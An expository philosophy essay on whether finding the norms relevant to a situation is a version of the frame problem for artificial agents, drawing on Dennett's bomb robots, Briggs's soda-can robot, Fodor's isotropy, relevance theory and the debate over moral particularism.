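# Norm Relevance and the Frame Problem in Artificial Agents

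## The frame problem, norms and contexts

An artificial agent that works among people has to follow their norms, the mostly unwritten rules about what one should, may and must not do in a given place. People know thousands of these rules, but only a few matter at any moment. Some philosophers and roboticists think that finding those few is a case of the frame problem, which arose in artificial intelligence at the end of the 1960s. In its broad form, this is the problem of how a machine can attend to what matters without first going through everything that doesn't.

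Suppose a helper robot is returning books to a library when its owner calls it. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe how a person handles such a call. The person answers quickly, whispers "hold on", leaves, and talks in a normal voice outside. On their account, the situation activates at least three norms: one should answer when someone calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly. An agent has to recall all three together. A robot that recalled only the first would talk on the phone in the library, or fail to answer its owner if it recalled only the second.

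The robot would also have stored norms for kitchens, funerals, lifts and hospital wards, and it has a second or two before the ringing becomes a nuisance. DARPA, the American defence research agency, used the same library call in *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) to explain why it had funded research on the subject. The programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, remarked that there "seems to be an enormous number of these norms" and that a situation activates only a relevant subset of them, extremely fast. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025) gives an example of a minor failure, a voice assistant that does not know to avoid reading out the weather to someone who is asleep.

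### What a norm is

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action A in a context C, provided that enough individuals in the community (i) follow the instruction and (ii) demand that others in the community follow it.

The second condition separates norms from shared habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so it is a preference, whereas queuing for the coffee is a norm. The definition does not require punishment, since a community might follow a norm so well that it never needs to punish anyone. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms because they cover many more actions and contexts.

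Norms come in three types. A prescription concerns what one should do (answer the call), a prohibition what one must not do (talk on the phone among the shelves), and a permission what one may do (whisper for a moment). The demand behind a prescription or prohibition also varies in strength, since a community may frown on an act or forbid it outright. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). They write a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where 𝔻 is the type and strength of the demand, A the action and C the context. "Be quiet" only becomes a norm once a context is added, as in "be quiet in a library". An agent that has stored this norm cannot apply it until it works out that it is in a library.

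### Painting and moving

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the original frame problem, known as the technical frame problem, in 1969 while trying to describe actions in mathematical logic. It had nothing to do with norms. McCarthy's draft *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) describes it as the problem of giving rules for the effects of actions without having to state everything that does not change.

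The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* sets out, needs only two effect rules:

- If someone paints an object in a certain colour, it has that colour straight afterwards.
- If someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place straight afterwards.

An object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its location follows from the rules. The first rule makes A blue just after the painting. Neither rule specifies how moving affects colour, so the premises allow a world in which the move turned A red again. A deduction must hold in every world that fits the premises, so we can't deduce that A is still blue in the garden.

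The obvious repair is to add the missing information as rules, which logicians call frame axioms. Two are enough here, one stating that moving a thing does not change its colour and the other that painting a thing does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 20,000 rules, almost all of them as trivial as "opening a window does not change who owns the piano". A designer cannot replace them all with a blanket rule that blue things stay blue, because painting a blue thing can change its colour.

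The designer wants the agent to assume by default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this default because it is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. An agent that concludes that moving an object left its color unchanged must be able to withdraw that conclusion if it learns that someone moved the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion.

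Solving the technical frame problem took longer than researchers had hoped. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz follows one proposal, which Raymond Reiter made in 1980. Suppose Alice is in a room and Bob walks in. Under Reiter's rule, Alice is still there afterwards if nothing contradicts it. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample to a related method of McCarthy's, which looked for the description of events with the fewest abnormal changes. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. McCarthy's method allowed a version in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives. Lifschitz points out that the example did not affect Reiter's rule, but researchers came to distrust the rule anyway. They accepted it again after noticing that the programming language Prolog already worked in much the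 same way, and by 2001 a program that checked manoeuvres for the Space Shuttle relied on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

A library robot needs this default as much as any other machine that reasons in logic. After it shelves a book, it should still assume that the building is a library and that it should keep its voice down. For this part of the problem, at least, engineers already have a working solution.

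### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers applied the name "frame problem" to a larger problem. The best-known version is a fable from Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon will bring the battery out, and pulls it. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 has this fact stored but fails to infer that the bomb will come out too.

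The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. So they build R2D1, which tags each implication as relevant or irrelevant to the job. R2D1 sits outside the door doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, each of which it has first found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

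The default of no change would not have saved any of them. R1 in effect relied on it, assuming that nothing moved except what its plan mentioned, but the bomb moved too. R2D1's failure is more instructive because it has a good test of relevance but applies it to everything. Dennett concludes that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and chooses the useful portion well without considering everything. The same problem can arise with norms. A library robot would make R2D1's mistake if it went through its rules for funerals, lifts and hospital wards, marking each one "does not apply here", while the phone kept ringing.

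Whether this is still the frame problem is disputed. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, reports that Hayes and McDermott protested that the philosophers' worries were unrelated to the original problem. Their objection has some force, since a frame axiom states what an action leaves unchanged and does not help a machine choose which of its facts to think about. Some philosophers of mind maintain instead that the original problem was a sign of deeper ones.

 

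Lormand adds that anyone who wants to understand human thought in computational terms must somehow meet the philosophers' challenges, whatever they are called. So a claim that norms raise "the frame problem" can only be about the wider difficulty, which the success of Reiter's default does not settle.

### Relevance, computation and qualification

The wider difficulty contains at least three problems, and a remedy for one may leave the others as they were.

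The relevance problem, which philosophers also call the epistemological frame problem, is how an agent can act on what matters in a situation without first examining everything that doesn't. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to context-dependent relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. The act and the facts are the same whatever the robot's task, but the task determines which facts matter. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters.

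Suppose a visitor in the library asks the robot for directions. The norm of quiet calls for a whisper. The robot's camera has registered the visitor's hearing aid and coat, the carpet, and the time on the wall clock. The hearing aid affects how loudly the robot should speak and the coat does not, but the coat might matter if the visitor were asking for the way out on a cold day. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this openness isotropy, meaning that anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant to any question.

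The computational frame problem is the problem of limiting reasoning to what is relevant, so that it finishes while the answer is still useful. In the norm version, Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every course of action a robot considers with its whole network of norms, so that it never breaks a prohibition, could quickly lead to "computational explosion". Suppose a robot delivering books has only ten options at each of six steps. It then has a million possible plans, and comparing each plan once with each of 2,000 norms takes two billion comparisons.

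Faster hardware and better indexes help with the computational problem, but much less with relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses web search as an example. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", among billions, in a fraction of a second. The puzzle is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task. Similarly, a good index would give the library robot every norm about hearing aids at once, but only if something had prompted the robot to look up hearing aids.

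The qualification problem is that no one can list in advance every condition under which a rule fails to apply. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, illustrates it with a rowboat. One can use the boat to cross a river if the oars and rowlocks are present, are unbroken, and fit each other. The list can grow until the rule is almost impossible to use, and someone will still think of another requirement. Norms have the same problem. One should keep quiet in a library, unless the fire alarm has failed and there is smoke, a reader has collapsed, it is story hour in the children's room, or the building has closed and the cleaners are calling to each other.

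McCarthy's remedy was again a default. One states that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts at hand. A designer can treat the library norm the same way, so that the robot stays quiet unless something it has taken into account overrides the norm. The designer then doesn't need an endless list of exceptions. But McCarthy added that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. The robot must still notice that smoke is a reason to shout, so handling the qualification problem this way depends on handling the relevance problem.

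### Contexts, stored norms and trained weights

Most people who build norm-following agents propose using the context to select the relevant norms. Malle and colleagues define context to include the place, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. The reading room at noon and the same room during an evening reception are different contexts, with different norms about wine.

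Context indexing means storing each norm under the contexts in which it holds, so that an agent retrieves the norm when it recognises one of those contexts. Sarathy and colleagues write their library norms in this form. Each begins with the condition that the agent is in a library, then classes an action as obligatory (being quiet), forbidden (yelling) or permissible (reading). An agent in a library can then reason with those norms alone, without considering norms for funerals. The idea also has support from human psychology. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, list context-sensitive activation among four basic properties of the human norm system.

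The agent then depends on context recognition, which means working out from perception and background knowledge which context it is in. Malle and colleagues see two ways to do this. The agent may gather features until one context becomes likely, and then activate the whole set of norms that belongs to it. Or it may let single features, such as a chair, somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, each activate their own norms without deciding which context it is in, on the assumption that features which occur together in the world will activate the right set. Either way, the agent has to pick out features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, since an agent can tell which features are relevant only within some wider context, which it must also recognise.

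Two kinds of machine face this task, possibly in different forms. An explicit norm system is a program that stores norms as separate statements and reasons over them. Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues built one for a robot that works in populated places. It represents social norms independently of any particular domain or language, and its planner takes them into account. A designer can inspect such a system to see which norm it applied.

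A learned model is a system, such as a language model, whose responses to norms come from trained weights rather than a stored list. Malle and colleagues were wary of learning methods that produce only behaviour. They argued that an agent trained on what people do, or on rewards, cannot express what it has learned, and that it cannot recognise a conflict between two norms because it has no norms to compare. The first objection applies less to language models, which can readily put norms into words. It is harder to tell whether they apply the right norm when nobody has mentioned norms. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests such models on the wider frame problem directly, by rewriting it as a prompt in ordinary language.

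A community's norms are finite in number and are already tied to contexts, so finding the relevant ones may be a smaller task that resembles the frame problem rather than an instance of it. It is also unclear whether indexing norms by context removes the difficulty or moves it from choosing among norms to recognizing the context.

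## The argument that finding the relevant norms is a frame problem

The case for treating the search for relevant norms as a real frame problem, and not just something like one, comes down to five claims:

1. An agent that works among people has very many norms.
2. Any fact about a situation could decide whether a given norm applies.
3. The agent cannot check every norm against every fact in the time it has.
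4. It must therefore select norms and facts before it checks them.
5. Selecting well takes a grasp of what is relevant, and the norms do not supply it.

If all five are true, an agent has to deal with the relevance problem before it can follow norms reliably, and giving it more norms will not help.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and premise 4 simply follows from premise 3.

Premise 3 is less secure than its simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose a robot has 2,000 norms and has registered 5,000 facts. Comparing each norm with each fact takes ten million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can finish in a moment. But some facts matter only in combination. Neither a child's presence in the library nor the fact that it is ten o'clock suspends the rule of quiet, but a child there at ten on a Saturday may mean it is story hour, when the rule doesn't apply. Five thousand facts make nearly 21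 billion groups of three, and comparing each group with each norm takes about 42 trillion comparisons. If a designer could name in advance the forty facts that ever bear on library norms, comparing groups of three would take fewer than 20 million.

So whether the agent can check everything depends on how many facts could matter, which is the subject of premise 2. The argument relies mostly on that premise and on premise 5, the claim that relevance has to come from somewhere other than the norms.

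### Whether any fact could matter

Premise 2 applies Fodor's idea of isotropy to norms. Chow (2013) illustrates the idea with an example in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* If you believe that your friend's team played tonight and that your friend drinks too much whenever it wins, the result of the match is evidence about whether your friend has beer in the fridge. Without those beliefs, the two facts seem unrelated. Because the connection depends on what else you believe, nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand.

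The football result can bear on a norm in the same way. If a guest should not ask for something that the host would be embarrassed not to have, then whether the guest may ask for a beer depends indirectly on that result.

Fodor contrasted this openness with the way we see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. The visual system uses a small store of its own information and has no access to what we know about the lines. Fodor called such a system encapsulated. Relevance poses little difficulty for it because it has so little information to search. General reasoning can draw on everything we know, so it faces what Fodor called "Hamlet's problem", which is when to stop thinking. Fodor concluded that no computational theory of the mind can explain this kind of reasoning.

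*Contra Isotropy* disputes isotropy, tracing it to a picture of the universe as one connected causal system and objecting that the principle conflicts with both our ordinary intuitions about relevance and successful scientific practice. Nobody treats the position of Jupiter as relevant to picking up a glass, but this shows only that people leave most things out. Premise 2 requires only that no one could have said in advance which things were safe to leave out, and the objection doesn't show that someone could have.

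A different qualification does limit the premise. In *Particularism Doesn't Flatten*, Hicks argues that someone who thinks every feature of a situation can be a moral reason need not think every feature can have direct moral relevance. The football result matters only as evidence about the state of the fridge, which is what makes asking for beer rude. So the features that matter directly to a norm may be few, while the facts that could reveal those features remain open-ended. Horgan and Timmons draw larger conclusions about morality from the frame problem in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), but premise 2 holds in this evidential form whether or not those conclusions are correct.

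An engineer could avoid the difficulty by building an encapsulated norm system, one that considers only a small, fixed set of facts. Such a system would be fast but easy to fool.

### One rule and a tower of cans

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs (2012) imagines a robot whose only moral rule is that it is wrong to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Several towers of different colours stand in a room, and the robot knows who owns each one. The red tower belongs to somebody who is away, and the operator owns the rest. Briggs uses a single rule because a program with only one can't pick the wrong rule or weigh it badly, so any mistake must come from the information that reaches it.

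The operator tells the robot, M1, to knock down the red tower, and M1 correctly refuses. But M1 also obeys simple movement commands: go straight, turn left, turn right, go backwards. The operator steers it to face the tower and tells it to go straight, and M1 drives into the cans. Nothing in its knowledge connects driving forward with knocking something over, so M1 doesn't apply the rule. Dennett's first robot failed in much the same way when it pulled out the wagon with the bomb on it.

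The programmer therefore adds an inference rule that going straight with a tower of cans directly ahead will destroy the tower. This rule covers one way of destroying the red tower, but the tower might also stand hidden behind another one, or M1 might knock over a neighbouring tower that topples into it. Each case needs another rule and perhaps better perception. If M1 can also move towers, throw objects and repaint towers, each of these abilities requires more rules. Repainting is especially awkward because M1 tells the towers apart by colour. Painting the red tower green knocks nothing down, but afterwards M1 may no longer recognise it as the one to protect.

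Even if the programmer somehow wrote every rule that could be needed, M1 would have to work through what they all imply. The four movement commands alone can form more than a million sequences of ten commands, any of which might be part of a trick. Briggs expects M1 to end up paralysed, like Dennett's later robots. In Briggs's military example, nobody wants a robotic weapons platform to spend an enemy attack computing the millions of ways its operators could misuse it.

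Some of the trouble in this thought experiment comes from its assumption that a programmer writes down consequences one at a time. Such a list will always miss some. A robot with a good physics simulator could predict the direct hit, the toppling neighbour and the thrown object from a single model, without a separate rule for each.

Briggs's operator next tries lying, which a simulator can't guard against. The operator tells a trusting version of the robot that its sensor is faulty and that the tower ahead is really green, and the robot knocks it down. An improved version believes its own sensors, so the operator says that the owner has just given the tower away, which also works. Once given an unethical order, another version stops believing anything the operator says. It resists every trick, but an honest user who forgets which tower is which can't explain the mistake, because the robot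 no longer believes the user.

M1's rule mentions only towers and owners, but by this stage, applying it correctly depends on whether the operator is honest, what they remember, and what they intended. Briggs thinks nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it may be far off.

### From one norm to many

M1 has one norm, which is always available, and must find the facts relevant to it. An agent with thousands of norms must also work out which of them apply to its situation.

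Suppose M1 has those thousands of norms and someone has truthfully told it everything about the room. The operator owns every tower of cans. The red one stands in front of a door with an exit sign above it, and a child has spent the morning building it. The ownership rule permits M1 to knock the tower down, but another norm requires people to keep fire exits clear, and a third forbids wrecking what a child has just made. The facts M1 has been given don't specify which norms they bear on. M1 has to see the tower as an obstruction to call up the norm about exits, and as somebody's work to call up the norm about the child. The tower is also red, metal, recyclable and about a metre tall, and only a few of the many true descriptions of it lead to a norm.

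The search for facts and the search for norms depend on each other. M1 would notice the door if it were looking for blocked exits, and it would look for blocked exits if it had the fire norm in mind. But noticing the door is what would bring the fire norm to mind.

In Malle and colleagues' view, an agent can exploit this circle. Most norms are specific to one context, so the first few the agent recalls already narrow down which context it is in. The agent then attends to further features that are relevant in the likely context, and these confirm the guess or count against it. It can also use the guess to predict other norms, and test those predictions by watching how people behave.

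The task is possible despite the circle, just as a crossword can be solved even though the across answers depend on the down ones. But the agent has to start somewhere, and a wrong start can go unnoticed for quite a while. If M1 starts from the ownership rule, it will check colours and owners, find everything in order, and have no reason to look at the door.

### The objection that norms form a finite list

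A community has a limited number of norms, unlike the facts about a room, which have no obvious end. An agent with 2,000 norms could try each in turn, so it would not need a clever way to select the relevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar concession about facts when discussing the frame problem, granting that a sufficiently simple robot can examine its whole database item by item. Chow agrees that a system with few enough beliefs can assess every one.

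This is a good reply to half of the problem. If M1 goes through the whole list, it needs no insight to reach the norm about fire exits. But it still has to determine whether each norm's condition holds, so it again faces an open-ended supply of facts. M1 can't get "exit blocked" directly from a camera. It has to infer this from a door, a sign, a stack of cans and some idea of how people leave a building in a hurry.

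An agent that goes through the whole list can also fail to recognise that a norm applies. A norm against phone calls in the reading room covers one kind of act, but a norm against embarrassing people covers indefinitely many, and an agent can reach it on the list without realising that it applies to reading out a visitor's overdue fines at the desk. The agent may also find two norms that conflict, since the human norm network is not a consistent set of principles, according to *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017).

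The objection succeeds for a robot with a short list of concrete norms in a building where little changes, because the robot can check everything that matters, which makes premise 3 false. For an agent that moves about more widely, the finite list makes the norms easy to search but does little to narrow down the facts it must check.

### The objection that norms name the facts to look for

Unlike most other things an agent knows, norms also include the conditions under which they apply. M1's rule mentions towers and owners, so M1 doesn't need to think about the carpet. An agent can start from a norm's condition, work out what would establish it, and look only for that. If so, the norms do give the agent a grasp of relevance, and premise 5 is wrong.

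Premise 5 is too strong as stated. Working backwards saves a lot of effort and rules out most of the irrelevant deductions that kept Dennett's robots busy. But an agent can only work backwards from a norm it has already picked. If each of 2,000 norms has three conditions, an agent that has picked none of them must answer 6,000 questions, and keep answering them as the scene changes. Some are easy, such as whether there is a phone in the room, but others take some investigation, such as whether anyone present is in mourning.

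A condition also specifies a fact without specifying the evidence for it. In terms of Hicks's distinction, the norm identifies what matters directly, which for M1 is who owns the tower. Nothing in the norm indicates that M1 should consider whether the operator is lying or whether somebody has repainted the cans. The wording may not fully specify even what matters directly, since an agent may need to grasp what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of a norm.

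Premise 5 would be more accurate if it were the claim that norms supply part of the grasp of relevance but not enough of it, though this makes the conclusion more modest. Most of what M1 lacks is ordinary knowledge of the world, such as that moving forward knocks things over, that paint hides colours, and that people sometimes lie. A robot that fetches and carries needs the same knowledge even if it has no norms. Following norms seems to involve the relevance problem because acting in the world generally does, and to add the smaller difficulty of recognising that a thing fits the description a norm uses.

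### The objection that people make mistakes too

The argument's standard may be too high. Premise 5 refers to selecting norms well, but people select them well enough for daily life without considering everything, even though they make mistakes fairly often. Similarly rough methods may be good enough for machines.

Drew McDermott made an early version of this reply. Most programs that reason with stored facts follow what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that an action directly concerns and leaving the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a tea-making robot that does this may lose track of a spoon resting in the cup. McDermott defended the strategy by arguing that people make such mistakes too. A novice at chess can see every piece on the board and still miss what a move will lead to.

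The economist Herbert Simon had already developed a more general view, bounded rationality, which holds that good reasoning has to allow for limited time and computing power. One of his methods is satisficing, which means deciding in advance what would be good enough and stopping the search once it is found. A library robot might handle the phone call in the first way it finds that breaks none of the norms it has considered.

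Sperber and Wilson (1996) give the fullest version of the reply in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, which answers criticism from Chiappe and Kukla in *Context selection and the frame problem*. Fodor held that rational thinking uses all the relevant evidence available. Sperber and Wilson doubt that anyone has ever done this. Suppose you are cooking for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food, that she raves about a restaurant known for its osso bucco, and that she complains about always getting kedgeree at your house, so you decide on osso bucco. Your choice is reasonable even though you didn't stop to recall everything else you know about her tastes, including her remark that one can't find good veal any more.

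They then define a piece of information as more relevant the more it changes what you believe and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket that might win $10, $500 or $1,000. Hearing that you have won $500 is more relevant than hearing that you have won one of the three prizes, because you learn more for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent message that requires you to solve a puzzle about square roots, because that message takes more effort to understand.

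Nobody can compare the relevance, in this sense, of all the available information, because doing so would take more effort than the result was worth. Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice and interprets it using whatever comes most readily to mind. This works better than chance because evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory. We notice sudden noises more than steady ones and faces more than feet, and memory tends to retrieve things together when they are useful together.

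They also have an answer to Hamlet's problem. A person usually has several trains of thought competing for attention. The mind can give more effort to one that is producing results and, after a short grace period, drop one that has stopped producing them. It only needs to register whether things are getting better or worse, without calculating how relevant anything is. In the library, the ringing phone would bring to mind the norm of answering, and the rows of silent readers the norm of quiet. Thinking about funeral etiquette for another minute would yield nothing, so the agent would drop it.

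Fodor thought that replies of this kind assume what they need to explain. To leave alone whatever an action doesn't concern, a program must already be able to separate one situation from another, and Fodor argued that this requires a prior judgement about what is relevant to each. In working programs, the programmer makes that judgement case by case, without any general principle. Appealing to human limits explains why an agent must ignore some things, but not which things it should ignore.

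Chow supports this rejoinder with the example of someone who deals with every task by considering only the top three items on their shopping list. This person would never run out of time but would hardly ever think of anything useful. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, can easily limit what people consider. But people also mostly consider the right things, and this needs explaining as much as their speed does. Chow argues that pointing to successful AI programs doesn't explain how people do this, because the programs' designers had already worked out what was relevant and built it in.

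Chow nevertheless thinks that Fodor's own arguments against heuristics are poor. A heuristic might recognise a type of situation from a few cues, without any wider judgement of relevance. Fodor had also argued that choosing a heuristic requires another method for choosing, which leads to an infinite regress. Chow replies that no choice is needed if a few features of the problem trigger the heuristic directly, or if it is built in. Either method will sometimes misfire, but no heuristic is guaranteed to work. If Chow is right, a sign on the door and a few shelves of books could be enough for a robot to start applying its library norms.

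Researchers also disagree about whether Fodor set the standard too high. Deise (2008), in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, argues that the whole case rests on a norm of rationality that nothing could satisfy, and that the objection to heuristics is no longer convincing once we replace it with a norm that people could at least in principle meet. Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work*, adds that Fodor compared everyday common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, so the gap between human thought and computational models may be an illusion. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends Fodor's comparison, arguing that everyday thinking does resemble scientific inference, though not exactly in the way Fodor proposed.

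Chow takes a position between the two camps. Chow thinks people don't solve the relevance problem in its full form, and seldom try to outside science and philosophy. They get by with heuristics, which work well because people's knowledge is already organised in a helpful way. For example, you can use a quick method to find a Sherlock Holmes story in a large bookcase if the books are arranged by author or genre, but no method will help much if they are in random order. Chow only sketches how the mind organises knowledge this way.

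For humans, the bounded-rationality reply seems right about when to stop thinking, and right that nobody has to consider everything. But Fodor and Chow are right that it doesn't, on its own, explain why the things people consider are usually the useful ones. This gap matters more for a robot. Sperber and Wilson can point to evolution and a lifetime of learning to explain why sudden noises and faces catch our attention. A new robot has neither, so its designers have to decide what it should notice first, or train it on something that will teach it this. That is a lot of work, but it doesn't lead to an infinite regress.

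Human shortcuts also work better because most people aren't trying to exploit them, whereas M1's operator is. A heuristic that ignores most of the facts may do well on average and still fail against someone who looks for the facts it ignores. Briggs discusses some protections that need little computation. One, from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is a counter that stands in for guilt. Whenever the robot learns that it has acted wrongly, the counter goes up and the robot behaves more cautiously, even if it never finds out what it missed. Briggs also suggests that a robot could estimate how far to trust its operator and use the estimate to decide how hard to check for manipulation. This is a sensible way to allocate limited effort, but the robot would have to base its estimate on what the operator says and does, and it would again need to know which of those things to take into account.

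## Whether general principles can fix what is morally relevant

The features that matter directly to a norm may be few, even if endless other facts could be evidence for them. In that case somebody could write them down as general principles, and an agent would at least know what to look for. Moral philosophers have disagreed for decades over whether this is possible. Generalists think that morality depends on principles such as "keep your promises", while particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny this. Part of the particularists' motivation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout the history of the subject, and none of their proposals has won wide agreement.

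In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons bring the frame problem into this dispute. Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules that one could write into a computer program, and this approach has never overcome the frame problem. Horgan and Timmons draw lessons about human thought from this failure, and argue that the lessons "bode well" for the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality and that people can master it anyway.

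The claim about mastery is easier to support. People cope with relevance every day, and if they do so without exceptionless rules, then learning right from wrong needn't consist of learning such rules. A conclusion about morality itself requires a further step, because grammar may consist of rules even though a fluent speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that generalists use this comparison against a similar argument. It also separates standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which people use when deciding what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but it doesn't help anyone choose a share. Facts about human thinking bear mainly on guides, so "bode well" is about as strong a phrase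 as the evidence allows about standards.

Particularists also have an argument that concerns reasons themselves and does not rely on psychology.

### A promise obtained by fraud

Suppose Ann promises to lend Ben her car on Saturday. Ordinarily her promise is a reason to lend it. But Ben got the promise by falsely telling her that his mother was in hospital, when he really wants to go to the races. Many people would think that Ann's promise gives her no reason to lend him the car. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, uses promises made under duress or fraud to illustrate the holism of reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another.

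Ben's fraud leaves the promise with no moral weight, rather than some weight that other reasons override. If Ben had been honest and Ann had kept the car to drive an injured neighbour to hospital, she would still owe him an apology, or perhaps the taxi fare. Because of the fraud, she owes him neither.

Dancy thinks reasons of every kind work this way. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, gives the example of a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Normally, if something looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken the drug, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour if you are protesting against a law that interferes with private life. Dancy sees no reason to expect moral reasons to be the only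 ones that always work the same way.

Particularists call Ben's fraud a defeater because it stops the promise from being a reason. An enabler must be present for a feature to be a reason at all, such as the fact that lending the car is permissible. Other circumstances only change a reason's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the wider debate gives the example of a funny remark. If the remark is offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it, but if the mood is unduly sombre, its humour may be a stronger reason than usual.

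This is a problem for anyone who wants to attach a fixed list of conditions to a norm. In Väyrynen's example of such a list, a promise is always a reason to act if it was informed and uncoerced, requires nothing impermissible, has not been cancelled by the person who received it, and meets a further condition, left blank to stand for whatever else turns out to matter. The need for a blank is another instance of the qualification problem, like McCarthy's rowboat example. The listed conditions also have exceptions. Fraud cancels Ann's promise, but perhaps not if she saw through the lie and promised anyway, and seeing through it may make no difference if Ben was also threatening her. A designer can't tell that a stored list is missing a condition until a case turns up that needs it.

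However, holism alone does not prove that the list never ends. It requires only that a feature's effect can vary from case to case, and this variation might still follow a pattern we could write down. Most replies to Dancy rely on this possibility.

### Principles that make room for exceptions

In 1930, long before Dancy, W. D. Ross proposed a more modest role for principles. He listed several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another duty may outweigh it. Ross thought people need judgement to decide what to do once all the duties are considered, because exceptionless principles cannot settle it.

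This fits Ann and the injured neighbour well. A weightier duty overrides her duty to keep the promise but doesn't cancel it, which is why she owes Ben an apology. The fraud is harder for Ross. He could say that the promise still has some force, but then Ann should feel at least slightly bad about refusing a man who tricked her. Otherwise he has to say that the duty only ever covered honestly obtained promises, which brings back the list of conditions.

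Some generalists accept the list but treat its items as parts of the reason. On their view, Ann's reason was that she made an informed, uncoerced promise to do something permissible, and so on, not simply that she promised. A reason described this fully may well count the same way everywhere. Critics worry that so many facts would seldom recur together, so people would hardly ever act for the same reason twice. Expanding the reason also doesn't help an agent with its search, since the agent has just as many things to check whether they are called conditions or parts of the reason.

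Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue instead that holism is compatible with principles. One example is the principle that the pleasure an act gives is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic. Pleasure then counts in favour of an act in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, yet the principle has no exceptions. Schroeder (2007) agrees in *A Matter of Principle*, pointing out that a generalisation only has to divide the possible cases into those where a feature counts for an act, against it, or not at all. Dancy has admitted that he was at times "rash enough" to claim that holism makes principles impossible.

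Dancy now argues that if reasons are holistic, any principles that happened to fit them would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that this depends on what goodness and rightness are. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, for instance, it would be no accident that such pleasures are good. Schroeder suspects that Dancy is really objecting only to the assumption that every reason derives from something that is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Someone could give up that assumption and still believe in generalisations without exceptions.

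McKeever and Ridge seem to be right about compatibility. But a principle could exist and still be far too long for anyone to use, so they need another argument to show that the list of exceptions is manageable. They appeal to practical wisdom, the ability to judge correctly in new circumstances if one has full information about them. They argue that a wise person could do this only if the possible reasons to check, and the things that could defeat those reasons, were fairly few.

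Schroeder objects that one can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anybody could judge correctly in every new situation. Besides, McKeever and Ridge allow that anything can be a reason for a belief and that almost anything can defeat such a reason, yet people still know things. Ann knows that her car is outside her house, although a thief, a tow truck or her sister might have moved it since breakfast, and she hasn't checked for any of these. This is a strong objection, because the wise person in the argument resembles Dennett's R2D1, which had to rule out each possibility before it could act. McKeever and Ridge could reply that the wise person grasps the principles implicitly and does no conscious checking. They would still have to explain how an implicit grasp directs the person to the right features, which is the relevance problem.

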